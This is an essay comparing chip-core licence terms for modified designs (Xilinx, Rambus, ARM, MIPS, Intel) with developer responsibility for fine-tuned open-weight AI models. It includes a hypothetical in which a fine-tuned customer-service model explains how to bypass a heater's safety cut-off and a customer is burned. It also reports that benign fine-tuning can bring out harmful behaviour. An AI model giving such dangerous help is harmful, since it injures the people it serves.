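# Warranty disclaimers for modified chip cores as a model for fine-tuned open-weight AI models

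## Soft cores, open-weight models and warranty disclaimers

A soft core is a reusable block of chip design supplied as source code. The company that wrote it, called an intellectual property (IP) vendor, licenses it to chip companies, which build it into their own products. Because licensees have the source code, they can also change the design, but according to Wikipedia, many vendors offer no warranty or support for modified designs.

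Open-weight AI models raise a similar problem. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, run it and alter it, often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data. The original developer may have run safety tests on the version it released, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or how much it helps with dangerous tasks. Those tests did not cover the derivative, the changed model that someone else's training produces. Practice in the chip trade seems to suggest that the original developer owes the fine-tuner nothing in that case. That may be right, but the argument relies on a claim about chips that has less support than one would expect, and on a loose use of the word "guarantee".

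### From source code to silicon

Core licensing developed after the mid-1980s, when the rising cost of chip factories encouraged companies to design chips and leave manufacturing to contract factories, known as foundries. *Open Source Semiconductor Core Licensing* (Greenbaum, 2011) puts revenue from cores at $140 million in 1998 and nearly $1.4 billion in 2007.

An engineer writes a core in a hardware description language, usually Verilog or VHDL, at a level of detail called register-transfer level (RTL). The code looks much like software. It specifies which values the circuit holds and how they change from one clock cycle to the next, but not which electronic components will implement the circuit.

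A synthesis program combines the RTL with a library of components that a particular foundry can make, and produces a netlist, which lists the components and their connections. Hundreds or thousands of circuits could carry out the same logic, so the designer sets targets for power, size and speed, and the program looks for a circuit that meets them. Other programs then place the components on the chip and route the wires between them, often in several rounds. The result is a drawing of the complete layout, in a format called GDSII, which the foundry uses to make the chip.

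Vendors sell cores at different points along this path. A soft core usually comes as RTL, which the licensee can read, tune and take to a range of foundries. This takes time and expertise, and the licensee cannot know in advance exactly how well the finished block will perform. A hard core comes as finished layout. It behaves predictably, but it generally works in only one foundry's process and the licensee cannot alter it. Netlists fall in between. Greenbaum counts them among soft cores, while other engineers class gate-level designs as firm cores. According to TechTarget's *IP core intellectual property core*, a firm core is easier to place and connect than a hard core but less portable than a soft one. People can't really read a netlist, so in practice the warranty question is about RTL.

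Some choices a licensee makes don't count as modifications. In the manual for its Cortex-R4F processor, ARM (2009) describes build options, planned for by the vendor, that let the licensee include or leave out pieces of logic before synthesis. AMD's *Make Only Allowed Modifications* (2023), a page from the guide to an error-correction core, states that users may choose from the options in a menu but should not otherwise change the design, because changes can upset its timing and its compliance with the communication protocol. For a language model, the closest equivalent to menu options would be the instructions and settings that a company supplies when it runs the model, while fine-tuning is closer to editing the RTL.

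### What fine-tuning changes

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set by training, often billions of them. They capture what the model has learned and, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), define its behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) strictly defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input.

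Training data and training code are not on that list, which is one reason "open-weight" differs from "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites Meta's Llama models, which come with restrictive licence conditions and with code for running the model but not for training it. A company that fine-tunes Llama therefore modifies the finished weights without having everything Meta used to produce them, whereas the licensee of a soft core has the source.

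In its plainest form, fine-tuning repeats one small step many times:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L measures how badly the model does on the new examples, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the step size. LoRA, a method that needs less computing power, leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. In both methods, L includes only what the fine-tuner put into it. If the new examples are all about invoices, no term in L penalises departures from the behaviour that the original developer tested, so that behaviour may or may not persist.

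Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, and Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that the models got better at the target tasks while other capabilities deteriorated. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning has also brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released.

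An engineer who edits a soft core's RTL changes code that a colleague can read and compare with the original. Model weights are as unreadable as a netlist, but they are easy to change because the training program does the editing. A fine-tuner knows which examples were used and can list every weight that changed, but may still not know how those changes affect the model's behavior.

Core vendors and open-weight developers are also in different positions after delivery. A vendor that licenses a core commercially has a contract with a known company. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the developer of a closed model can add content filters and controls access to the model. An open-weight developer gives up that control. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how users can copy, fine-tune and redistribute the weights where the developer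 cannot observe them. The developer also cannot revoke the release.

### Two modifications

Suppose a licensee buys a bus controller, the block that manages traffic between a processor and the devices around it. The core counts clock ticks to wait up to one millisecond for a device to answer. At 30 MHz that takes 30,000 ticks, which fits in a 15-bit counter with a maximum of 32,767. The licensee wants to run the chip at 300 MHz, where the wait takes 300,000 ticks, so an engineer widens the counter to 19 bits but overlooks a second line of code that still compares only the lowest 15 bits of the count and the target. The controller now gives up after 5,088 ticks, or about 17 microseconds, and slower devices become unreachable.

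Although the figures are invented, the hazard is real. Phil Rose of Cadence Design Systems, which both sells and uses cores, raised this worry about counters at higher clock speeds in an undated paper from the early years of the PCI Express bus. Rose also thought bus and network controllers were less clear-cut than processors. A processor's specification breaks down neatly into instructions, but a communication protocol's specification is hard to divide into separate functions.

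Suppose a heater manufacturer downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on old customer-service transcripts in which staff nearly always gave people what they asked for. The fine-tuned model explains how to bypass a safety cut-off, which the original model refused to do, and a customer gets burned.

Companies use open models for this kind of work. Salesforce built Koa on Nvidia's Nemotron architecture and trained it on synthetic business data for jobs such as routing support cases, according to *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data* (Wheatley, 2026). Intercom, which sells customer-service software, was spending $250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarization task before it switched to a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026). Neither account mentions any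 harm to a customer.

### Five legal terms

The licensee and the heater company could ask their suppliers for five different things, all of which people loosely call "guarantees". *Representations, Warranties and Indemnification* (Contreras, 2022), a chapter of a licensing textbook, treats each of them separately.

An express warranty is a promise the supplier states outright. For software and similar goods, the usual promise is that the product will work, or "substantially" work, according to its specifications and documentation. The vendor of the bus controller might promise that it follows the bus standard at 30 MHz. Such warranties commonly exclude changes by the customer. Contreras says that alteration may void a warranty, but the sample clause in the chapter only frees the licensor from correcting errors that arise in connection with someone else's modification. Under a clause like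 that, the licensee has no claim over the counter, but might still have one over a fault in a part of the core that the edit didn't affect.

The law can also add warranties that the contract doesn't state. Under the American Uniform Commercial Code, goods carry an implied warranty of merchantability, meaning among other things that they are fit for their ordinary purposes. If the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose, and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment, the law adds a warranty of fitness for that purpose. Contreras notes that the relevant part of the Code covers sales of goods, not licences, but lawyers who draft licences use the familiar "as is" disclaimer to exclude these warranties anyway, in case a court applies the Code by analogy.

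Support is a service that includes answering questions, fixing errors and supplying updates. A licensor may refuse any performance warranty but sell support through a maintenance programme. The terms for one prototyping kit from Synopsys, another large IP vendor, have separate "Warranty Disclaimer" and "No Support" clauses. Support can matter more to a buyer than the warranty does. When Greenbaum asked why commercial products contained so few open-source cores, the reasons were mostly worries about dependability, maintenance and support.

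In an indemnity, one party agrees to cover the other's losses from claims by outsiders. In technology licences, these claims typically come from patent or copyright owners who allege infringement. The sample indemnity in Contreras excludes any infringement that would not have happened without the licensee's modification, and in those cases it requires the licensee to indemnify the licensor instead. This kind of indemnity would not help the heater company, because its burned customer is not alleging infringement.

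A limitation of liability restricts what one party can recover from the other. It contains no promise about the product. It may exclude whole types of loss, such as lost profits, or cap the total, often at a multiple of the fees paid, which would be zero for a free download. Drafters often exempt personal injury and death from these clauses because courts are unlikely to enforce them in those cases.

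A "safety guarantee" for a model, if it means a promise about the model's behavior, would be an express warranty. To be useful, it would need to specify that the model, exactly as released and run with stated settings, refuses at least a certain share of the requests in a named test. Contreras describes how software licensors limit their warranties against malicious code to the moment of delivery, and a developer could likewise limit a safety warranty to the moment of release. Developers publish test results, but these are not obviously promises about how a model will behave in use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends model cards and evaluation data because they help outsiders study a system.

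People who ask for a guarantee may want something other than a warranty, such as support (the developer fixes the model if it goes wrong) or an indemnity (the developer pays if a third party sues). The distinction matters in practice because a developer that never gave an express warranty has none to withdraw when somebody fine-tunes the model, so its disclaimer applies mainly to implied warranties.

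### The Wikipedia sentence

The chip side of the comparison starts from a claim in Wikipedia's article on IP cores. According to the article, RTL lets chip designers modify a core's functions, "though many IP vendors offer no warranty or support for modified designs". An old copy of the article, *Semiconductor intellectual property core*, made some time after July 2014, has these words with no footnote or warning. By December 2020 an editor had added the tag "citation needed", which appears in a copy on a law blog, *Semiconductor intellectual property core* (2020). In late 2026 the live article still has both the claim and the tag, and nobody has supplied a source in almost six years.

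The claim may still be true, and people in the industry have written things that are consistent with it. Rose wrote that if the user makes the changes, "this can impact the warranty for the core". Suppliers do not always support such changes, which also raise contractual questions about liability and who owns the new code. Rose wrote that the vendor can instead make the change itself, sometimes for free if other customers would want it and otherwise for a fee. AMD's instruction not to modify its core is also consistent with the claim.

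This is decent evidence that the practice exists but weak evidence of how common it is. Rose wrote "can" and "not always", which is much milder than "many vendors offer none". AMD's page is technical advice about a single core, not a contract. No one in these sources has counted vendors, so "many" is only a plausible guess.

### Three questions in one

Whether model developers can copy chip vendors' warranty disclaimers involves three questions, each requiring different evidence. The first is what happens to the warranties in a chip licence when the licensee edits the core. The licence might withdraw all of them, or only those covering faults that the edit caused, and the only way to find out is to read the contracts.

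A narrow exclusion works if someone can tell which faults the modification caused. With the bus controller, an engineer can compare the two versions of the code, find the 15-bit comparison and show that the vendor's original never had the problem. The heater company can ask the released model and the derivative the same question, but it cannot trace a fault to a line of code, and it may not think to ask about cut-off switches until someone has been hurt. If fine-tuning routinely changes behaviour far removed from the intended task, there is a stronger case both for a broad disclaimer and for making the fine-tuner retest the model.

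A disclaimer may largely settle whether the vendor or its licensee is responsible for harm, since both agreed to it and the loss is often commercial. But the customer with the burned hand has no agreement with the model's developer and has probably never heard of that developer, so a disclaimer may not settle who is responsible for the injury.

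## What chip licences say about modified cores

If vendors refuse to warrant modified cores, their licences should include that refusal. This section examines six public licences: two from Xilinx and one each from Rambus, ARM, MIPS Technologies and Intel. None has quite the clause that the Wikipedia sentence suggests, a warranty that covers the core until the licensee edits it and then lapses. In three of the licences the vendor more or less forbids editing and warrants the core as delivered, while in the other three the vendor allows editing but promises little or nothing about the core even before it is edited. A licensee who edits a core most clearly loses support and, in one contract, the right to use the core's name.

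### Editing forbidden, delivered core warranted

Xilinx makes field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuitry the customer sets up after manufacture by loading a file. It also licenses cores for them, and AMD, which bought the company in 2022, still publishes Xilinx's *Core License Agreement*. Clause 4.6 forbids the licensee to modify or alter the materials. The clause before it forbids decrypting them or turning them into readable form, so some licensees presumably never see the source code.

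In return, the licensee gets a limited warranty. The agreement defines an "Error" as a repeatable failure to conform substantially to the core's published data sheet. If the licensee reports an Error in writing within a year, Xilinx must correct it, provide a workaround or replace the core. If Xilinx thinks none of these is commercially feasible, it may end the licence and refund the fee. It disclaims every other warranty, and its total liability cannot exceed the fees it received for that core.

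The warranty clause has no exception for modified cores and hardly needs one, because a licensee that modifies a core, for example by widening the counter in its bus controller, has broken the contract. Xilinx may terminate the licence if the licensee doesn't fix the breach within thirty days. An exhibit for each product can override the general terms, so the rules may be looser for some cores.

Rambus' *Commercial IP Technology License Agreement* has similar terms. It cites a European Union regulation from 2021, so it dates from 2021 or later. The licensee may modify the core only if the order form for that purchase expressly permits it. Rambus warrants for six months that the core will substantially conform to its specification. If Rambus fails to correct a fault, the licensee gets only a refund of its licence fees.

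An exhibit covers support, which customers buy separately by the hour. Rambus supports the technology only as Rambus delivered it. It has no duty to help with problems caused by the licensee's modifications, or with any problem that it cannot reproduce at its own facility. Suppose the order form did allow the wider counter, and the licensee then finds two faults. The first is the comparison that still reads only 15 bits, and the second is in the unmodified logic that decides which device may use the bus next. Rambus owes no help with the first. It probably does owe help with the second, provided the licensee can show it happening in the original files. The exclusion is therefore closer to "no support for the modification" than to "no support for modified designs", and it is fairly manageable for a licensee that keeps a clean copy of the original.

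The third licence of this kind, ARM's *Technology License Agreement* (2001) with the chip company Marvell, was negotiated. ARM let Marvell "use and copy" the design materials for two processor cores but modify only some of the documentation. Marvell could sell only chips containing a compliant core, and the definition of "compliant" left almost no room for changes. The core had to execute every instruction in ARM's instruction set and no others, take the number of clock cycles the datasheet specified for each, and pass verification before Marvell distributed the chip.

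ARM gave more in return than the standard forms do. It warranted that a competent semiconductor manufacturer could use the materials to produce a core that worked as documented, and it promised to correct any errors that prevented this. It also agreed to provide two years of fixes and up to twenty person-days of advice a year on the cores, both for fees that the public copy leaves out. Everything beyond the express promises came "as is".

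All three licences make sense because a vendor can safely promise that a core matches its data sheet if it knows what the core is, and forbidding edits is the simplest way to know. None of the three vendors seems to treat an edited core as dangerous.

### Editable source at the licensee's risk

An older Xilinx source-code licence (2001) let customers modify the source for their own internal use, on the terms in clause 3, which the current licence forbids. Customers accepted the source code "as is" and modified it solely at their own risk, and Xilinx accepted no liability for the modifications. Xilinx's normal support, including the hotline, documentation and upgrades, did not cover source code.

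This is the closest match to Wikipedia's claim, but the trigger is receiving the core in editable form rather than modifying it. Clause 3 covers modifications "or other uses" of the source, and the refusal of support applies to the source code itself. A licensee that synthesised the core without changing it would also have had no hotline support.

It is less clear whether the warranty covers source code. In clause 9, Xilinx warrants that the licensed materials will substantially conform to their specifications for one year from shipment, with correction, replacement or a refund as the only remedies. The licensed materials are defined to include the source code, which clause 3 supplies "as is". One reading is that the warranty covers the source code as shipped, and clause 3 excludes only the licensee's changes. A stricter reading is that the warranty covers only the other files. Clause 3 begins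 by overriding anything contrary in the agreement, which supports the stricter reading, but those words may apply only to the ban on sharing source code with outsiders. The licensee is responsible for the counter on either reading, but responsibility for the fault in the untouched logic depends on which reading a court prefers.

Clause 3 also makes every modification the sole property of Xilinx, although the licensee need not hand it over. Xilinx would therefore own the widened counter while refusing all liability for it. The ownership rule is probably meant to protect the vendor's freedom to develop its own product, since a licensee that owned an obvious improvement could later sue the vendor for making the same one. MIPS Technologies gave a similar reason for having a customer promise not to enforce certain patents against MIPS or its other licensees. Rambus also takes ownership of modifications.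 Intel lets the licensee own whatever it changes independently, but refuses the risk just as firmly. Vendors can thus have opposite rules on ownership and the same rule on risk, so knowing who owns a modification tells us little about who is liable for it.

### Editing on conditions

The most elaborate terms are in the *Master Technology License Agreement for MIPS Architecture and MIPS Cores* between MIPS Technologies and Cavium Networks, a Californian chip company. The agreement took effect in December 2003. MIPS licensed both architectures, which specify the instructions a processor executes, and cores, which are particular circuit designs that execute them.

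By default, Cavium may not modify a core. It may choose among the options in the implementor's guide, as long as the finished layout behaves identically to the configured RTL on every clock cycle. To make any other changes, it must also license all of the architecture that the core implements. A customer that licensed only the core on these terms could not edit it. MIPS did sell core-only licences, such as MIPS Technologies' *Master Technology License Agreement for MIPS Cores* with the Israeli company Wintegra, though Wintegra's terms on editing may have differed.

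If Cavium meets that requirement, clause 2.4.2 lets it modify the core, subject to five conditions:

- MIPS Technologies does not support the modifications under the core's support terms, although it may help under the architecture's.
- The finished core must pass a compatibility test, using test programs that MIPS supplies.
- Any fee that Cavium owes for each use of the original core stays payable for the modified one.
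- Cavium pays whichever royalty is higher, the one for the architecture or the one for the core.
- Cavium may not sell the resulting chips under the core's trademark, only under the architecture's.

Under the royalty rule, Cavium could not save money by editing a core until it counted as Cavium's own design. The trademark rule protects Cavium's customers as well as MIPS. For example, a later schedule to the agreement includes a core called the 34Kc. A buyer who sees that name on a data sheet will expect the circuit that MIPS designed and documented. Once Cavium has altered the core, the chip can no longer carry the name 34Kc, but it can still carry a mark such as MIPS32, which refers to the instructions the processor runs.

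In clause 11 each party disclaims all warranties, express or implied, for everything the agreement covers. Cavium has no warranty on any core, whether or not it has rewritten it, so none of the conditions withdraws one. MIPS Technologies also disclaims any warranty that a core which passes the compatibility test will be compatible "in all respects" with the architecture. Passing the test lets Cavium sell the core but gives it no warranty to rely on if an incompatibility turns up later. This is cautious for a company that wrote the test, but reasonable, since no finite set of programs exercises everything a processor can do.

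A separate support clause confirms that MIPS has no duty to maintain deliverables that Cavium modified outside the rules of clause 2.4. If Cavium followed the rules, the agreement excludes "any such modifications" from core support. That need not mean the whole core, so MIPS may still have to fix bugs in the parts Cavium left alone. Cavium would also presumably keep receiving fixes for the original design as long as it paid the maintenance fee, and could copy them into its own version.

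MIPS Technologies' *MIPS Core Technology Schedule*, which the same two companies agreed in September 2010 for sixteen years, gives more detail on which changes MIPS would allow. It covers one architecture, ten processor cores and a cache controller. Cavium may leave out the floating-point unit, which handles arithmetic on fractions, but must keep every basic processor instruction. It may add instructions only in places that the architecture reserves for them, or through extensions that MIPS has approved. The stated aim of one restriction is to prevent new de facto standards from forming around the architecture without approval. The conditions therefore mostly protect compatibility, meaning that software written for one MIPS chip should run on another. They have little to do with physical safety, so anyone adapting them for that purpose would need a different test.

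The schedule also softens the rule against editing. Two of the cores contain blocks that MIPS set aside for customers to modify, and some of the cores accept instructions that the customer defines. Cavium may edit the RTL as far as these features require, despite clause 2.4. In exchange, Cavium agrees not to assert its intellectual-property rights in the results in certain ways, and MIPS Technologies keeps the right to develop the same enhancements itself. The location of the edit matters because a vendor that has planned for changes in one block can treat them much more like configuration options than like changes to the rest of the design.

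### Everything "as is"

Intel's *License Terms and Conditions for Hardware Reference Designs and/or Design Examples* is the simplest of the six. A reference design is a sample circuit that shows customers one way to use Intel's programmable chips. If it comes as source code, the licensee may modify it. Intel gives no warranty and owes no maintenance or support, whether or not the licensee modifies the design. Under the licence, no statement about the design's suitability or performance, by Intel's employees or anyone else, counts as a warranty.

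The licence also caps Intel's total liability at the fees the licensee paid or $1,000, whichever is less. A company that paid $50,000 could therefore recover at most $1,000, and a licensee that paid no fees could recover nothing. Intel has no duty to defend the licensee against patent claims.

These terms expressly exclude Intel's MegaCore functions, the cores it offers as products, so they show how Intel distributes examples but little about how it sells cores. Intel is presumably generous with the examples because licensees may use them only in Intel devices. Of the six sets of terms, these put the licensee in the position closest to that of someone who downloads an open-weight model, with broad permission to edit and no promise about the result. But it would be odd to say that Intel withdraws a guarantee from people who modify its designs.

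### What editing costs the licensee

The table lists each licence's terms for modified cores. "Infringement cover" means the vendor's indemnity against claims that the core infringes someone else's intellectual property.

| Licence | May the licensee edit the core? | Warranty on the delivered core | Support after editing | Infringement cover after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xilinx, current | No | One year: fix, workaround, replacement or refund | Not addressed, since editing breaches the licence | Continues, except to the extent the edit caused the claim |
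| Rambus | Only if the order form permits it | Six months: fix or refund | None for problems the edit caused | Continues, unless the core would not infringe but for the edit |
| ARM–Marvell, 2001 | Not in any way that makes the core non-compliant | Materials are sufficient to build a core that works as documented | No specific rule for edited cores | Continues, unless the claim would not exist but for an edit that ARM neither made nor authorised |
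| Xilinx, 2001 | Yes, internally | One year's conformity, but source code "as is" | None for source code, edited or not | None, edited or not |
| MIPS Technologies–Cavium, 2003 | Yes, on five conditions | None | None for the edits under the core's terms; some possible under the architecture's | Continues, unless the infringement would not exist but for the edit |
| Intel | Yes, if it comes as source code | None | None, edited or not | None, edited or not |

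Wikipedia's claim about support is mostly right. Licensees who may edit a core get no ordinary support for their edits, although Xilinx and Intel withhold it from unmodified source code too. The claim about warranties is true only in a weak sense. No vendor in the table warrants a licensee's changes, but in two of the licences the vendor disclaims all warranties, so editing makes no difference. The licences with the clearest warranties mostly don't permit editing. The 2001 Xilinx licence comes closest to letting the licensee edit in exchange for giving up a warranty, but its drafting leaves the terms of that exchange unclear.

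Six licences are a small and unrepresentative sample. The ARM and MIPS contracts are public because American securities rules require listed companies to file their important agreements, so they come from large deals with lawyers on both sides. They are also old, and the filed copies omit prices, liability caps and other passages. One omitted passage comes directly after ARM's warranty and could contain a time limit or even an exclusion for modified cores. The Xilinx, Rambus and Intel documents are standard forms. Big customers can often negotiate better terms, and Rambus's permission to edit would appear in an order form that outsiders never see. The sample includes no negotiated contracts from after 2010 and no open hardware licences, such as CERN-OHL and Solderpad, under which engineers publish designs for anyone to use and change. The table therefore shows that each arrangement exists,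 but not which is most common.

### The "but for" test

Vendors that separate their own faults from the licensee's do so most carefully for infringement claims. MIPS Technologies agrees to defend Cavium against third-party claims that the deliverables, as MIPS provided them, infringe the third party's intellectual property. The indemnity excludes infringement by a modification only if the infringement "would not have occurred but for such modification".

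The test asks what would have happened without the edit. Write I(original) = 1 if the vendor's own design infringes the patent in question and 0 if it doesn't, and I(modified) likewise for the licensee's version. The claim falls on the licensee only when

I(modified) = 1 and I(original) = 0.

If the original core already infringed the patent, the vendor pays, however much the licensee changed elsewhere in the design. Suppose a licensee widens the timeout counter in a bus controller, and the owner of a patent on a method of sharing a bus sues over the edited controller. If the vendor's code already used that method, the vendor has to defend the claim despite the wider counter. If the patent instead covers the new kind of timeout counter, the original would not have infringed it, and the licensee has to defend the claim itself.

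A licensee that modifies a core may have to defend the licensor as well as itself. Under clause 12.2, Cavium must defend MIPS Technologies if a third party sues MIPS over Cavium's modification. The two companies' indemnities have similar wording, but MIPS's obligation counts towards the cap on its total liability, while Cavium's falls outside the cap.

ARM and Marvell agreed to a similar pair of indemnities, but ARM's exclusion covers only modifications that ARM neither made nor authorised. MIPS excludes modifications by Cavium and also those that MIPS itself makes at Cavium's request. Having the vendor make the modification, as Rose suggests, would therefore do little to protect Cavium if a patent owner objected to the change. It would be more useful to a Rambus customer who wanted support, because Rambus supports customisation that it carries out itself under an agreed statement of work.

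Xilinx's current licence uses a different formula, refusing to pay "to the extent caused by" someone else's modification. This can give a different result from a "but for" test. Suppose a patent covers feature A combined with feature B, and the vendor's core has A and the licensee adds B. There would be no infringement without the edit, so a pure "but for" test puts the entire claim on the licensee, even though the vendor supplied half of the infringing combination. "To the extent" leaves room to divide the cost between them. The MIPS clause contains both phrases, so lawyers could dispute which test applies.

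The "but for" test suits infringement because a patent has a fixed text and both versions of the design still exist, so people can compare each version with the text. In principle the test would also work for malfunctions like the bus controller's, and Rambus's rule on support implies something similar. But none of the five vendors applies it to injuries, so citing these clauses as a precedent for deciding who pays for a burned hand goes beyond what they cover.

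### Injuries

The vendors' terms on injuries mostly don't depend on whether the licensee modified the core. Rambus's terms go furthest, requiring the licensee to indemnify Rambus against third-party claims for personal injury or death caused by the licensee's products. The clause makes no exception for products that fail because of a fault in Rambus's unmodified core.

Other vendors' terms depend on the kind of product the core is used in. Under the 2001 Xilinx licence, the core is not intended for uses including aviation, life support and weapons, or for any other application where a failure could injure someone. A licensee that supplies a chip for such a use must cover Xilinx's losses from injury claims, even if the claimant alleges that Xilinx designed the core negligently. MIPS Technologies disclaims liability for damages from the use of its technology in aviation, medical, nuclear or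 ultra-hazardous products. Intel does not authorise the use of its designs as critical components in life-support systems without written approval from its president.

These vendors refuse responsibility for injuries even when the core is the one they tested, which complicates the comparison with fine-tuned models. The chip licences were meant to support the argument that a developer takes responsibility for the model it tested, but not once someone changes it. A model developer that copied these vendors would refuse responsibility for the heater customer's burn even if the manufacturer had used the released model without fine-tuning, so it would need some other reason for refusing.

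The current Xilinx licence also requires the licensee to thoroughly test any system containing the core for safety before using or distributing it. This duty applies even though the licensee may not edit the core, presumably because Xilinx cannot know what the licensee will connect it to. The clause doesn't specify any tests or a pass mark, so the licensee decides how much testing is thorough. The licensee also doesn't have to send Xilinx the results.

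## How a modified core is tested again

A chip company can manage without a vendor's warranty on its edits because it can test the edited core itself. It has the core's specification and commercial tools for comparing one version of a circuit with another. It also has a strong financial reason to use them, because if an edit turns out to be wrong, the company must pay for a new set of masks, the stencils a foundry uses to print a chip, and a warranty like Xilinx's or Rambus's would not help much with that cost. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens, which sells such tools, writes in the company's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that a set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars at the 3-nanometre generation.

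The tools answer narrower questions than "does this core work?", though, and the most powerful of them works best when nobody has changed anything.

### Proving that two circuits match

Suppose a heater has three temperature sensors, a, b and c. Each gives 1 when it detects overheating, and a small circuit cuts the power when at least two of them agree. An engineer writes the rule as

f = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

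and a synthesis program finds a version with one gate fewer:

g = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))

An equivalence checker looks for an input on which f and g differ. In effect, it feeds both outputs into an XOR gate, which gives 1 only when its two inputs disagree, and tries to prove that the result is always 0. With three inputs, there are only eight cases. The last column of the table is for a third circuit, h, in which the engineer has deliberately replaced the second AND gate of g with an OR.

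| a | b | c | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns for f and g match, so the two circuits are equivalent. A block with 100 inputs would need about 10^30 rows, so real checkers use logical deduction instead of listing every case. They also divide the work by pairing up the storage elements in the two versions and comparing the logic that lies between one storage element and the next. A successful proof covers every possible input, which simulation can do only for small designs.

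The proof fails for h, which simplifies to a OR b OR c and cuts the power when any sensor trips. The checker reports a counterexample such as a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, where f gives 0 and h gives 1. The counterexample doesn't show whether the change is a bug or an improvement. A manufacturer that wanted a more cautious heater would prefer h, but one whose heaters each had one noisy sensor would find that they kept switching themselves off. To decide, the engineer needs a new requirement, such as "cut the power whenever at least one sensor trips", and can then prove that h meets it.

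The failed comparison still shows how much the edit changed. The circuits f and h differ only in the three rows where exactly one sensor trips. If the engineer excludes those rows, the checker can prove that the edit changed nothing else. Similarly, the licensee that widened the timeout counter in its bus controller can prove that the logic deciding which device uses the bus next is identical in both versions, and can concentrate its testing on the timer.

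This second proof covers the bus-sharing logic on its own. That logic will respond to the same inputs in the same way, but the new timer will send it timeouts at different moments, so the licensee still has to test the two parts together.

### ARM's procedure

Under its 2001 licence from ARM, Marvell could not distribute unverified chips, except for a limited number of prototypes. The recipients had to know that the device had not passed and agree to keep their use of it confidential. Marvell first synthesised ARM's RTL into a netlist. It then laid out the circuit and produced a second netlist, which included the signal delays calculated from the physical layout. Clause 3 gave it several ways to check the result. The one based on equivalence checking had four steps:

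1. Compare the first netlist with ARM's RTL, using an equivalence checker.
2. Compare the second netlist with the first, to find anything that changed during layout.
3. Simulate ARM's functional test vectors on the second netlist. Test vectors are sets of input values with the outputs that a correct circuit should give.
4. Run static timing analysis, which adds up the delays along each path through the circuit and checks that every signal arrives in time for the clock tick that needs it.

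Marvell then sent the logs to ARM, which had ten working days to reply. The logs had to show no errors, apart from any the two companies had agreed to waive. Marvell also had to keep the netlists and logs for every synthesis it used in production, and ARM could audit them.

Marvell could choose simulation instead. It would then skip both equivalence checks and run ARM's architecture validation suite on the second netlist, along with the test vectors and the timing analysis. Or it could propose its own method at least ninety days before finishing the chip's layout. If ARM rejected the proposal, it had to give written reasons and list the changes it wanted.

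If none of this produced a verified core, Marvell had to manufacture a test chip, run a set of test vectors and the validation suite on it, and send ARM the logs and five sample chips. ARM could then repeat the tests. If ARM failed to confirm a result in time, the test chip counted as verified.

This demanding procedure verifies an implementation of ARM's design, but it can't show whether a new function is correct. The licence defines the RTL in the first step as the files ARM delivered. If Marvell had edited those files, a netlist made from the edited version would normally fail the comparison. Marvell could have passed the comparison by using its edited RTL as the reference, but that would only have shown that the synthesis program translated the edit faithfully, including any mistakes. The simulation route is probably weaker at detecting edits, since it could miss a small change that none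 of the vectors or validation programs exercised.

### Two test suites at MIPS

Cavium's licence from MIPS Technologies allows edits under certain conditions, so the test procedure has to cover cores that are supposed to differ from the original. Exhibit B therefore provides two sets of tests. If Cavium has only configured a MIPS core and laid it out, it runs a "verification test suite". When it tests the netlist, it uses a test bench from MIPS, which is a simulated environment that feeds inputs to the core and records its outputs. If Cavium has modified the core, it runs "architecture verification programs" and builds its own test bench for a netlist test.

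The second set of tests is presumably looser. A modified core can't meet the cycle-by-cycle match that MIPS requires of a core that has only been configured, so MIPS instead requires it to execute the architecture's instructions correctly, which it should still do after the edit. A modified core that multiplies more slowly than the original could probably pass, and so could one with a fault in an added feature that the architecture doesn't describe.

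MIPS Technologies is strict in other respects. Cavium must use the latest version of the tests, unaltered, and repeat them for each manufacturing process it will use in volume. It can test either the final production netlist or actual chips. It must give MIPS the logs and everything else needed to rerun the tests, along with at least ten working chips if it tested chips. MIPS then has thirty days to review the results. If it doesn't respond in that time, the results count as a pass, as with ARM's test chips. MIPS may also waive errors.

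Cavium must also test every unit that comes off the production line, but it can use its own normal procedure. This testing is for manufacturing defects rather than the design errors covered by the earlier tests. At least once a quarter, Cavium must also tell MIPS about any material errors it has come across in what MIPS delivered, which should help MIPS fix the original for its other customers.

This is the better precedent for a conditional disclaimer. The modifier runs a fixed set of tests that the vendor wrote, and the vendor can check the results. But the tests cover only what the modified core still shares with every other core of the same architecture.

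### Testing what is new

Whoever adds a function has to write the tests for it. Engineers usually begin with regression testing, rerunning the tests the old design passed to see whether the edit broke anything. They then add tests for the new behaviour and measure coverage, the proportion of the design or its specification that the tests exercised.

In the widened counter, the overlooked 15-bit comparison makes the bus controller give up after 5,088 ticks instead of 300,000. An equivalence check between the edited RTL and its netlist still passes, because the synthesis program has built the faulty comparison exactly as written. Static timing analysis also passes, because it checks delays within a single clock period, about 3.3 nanoseconds at 300 MHz, not whether a wait lasts a millisecond.

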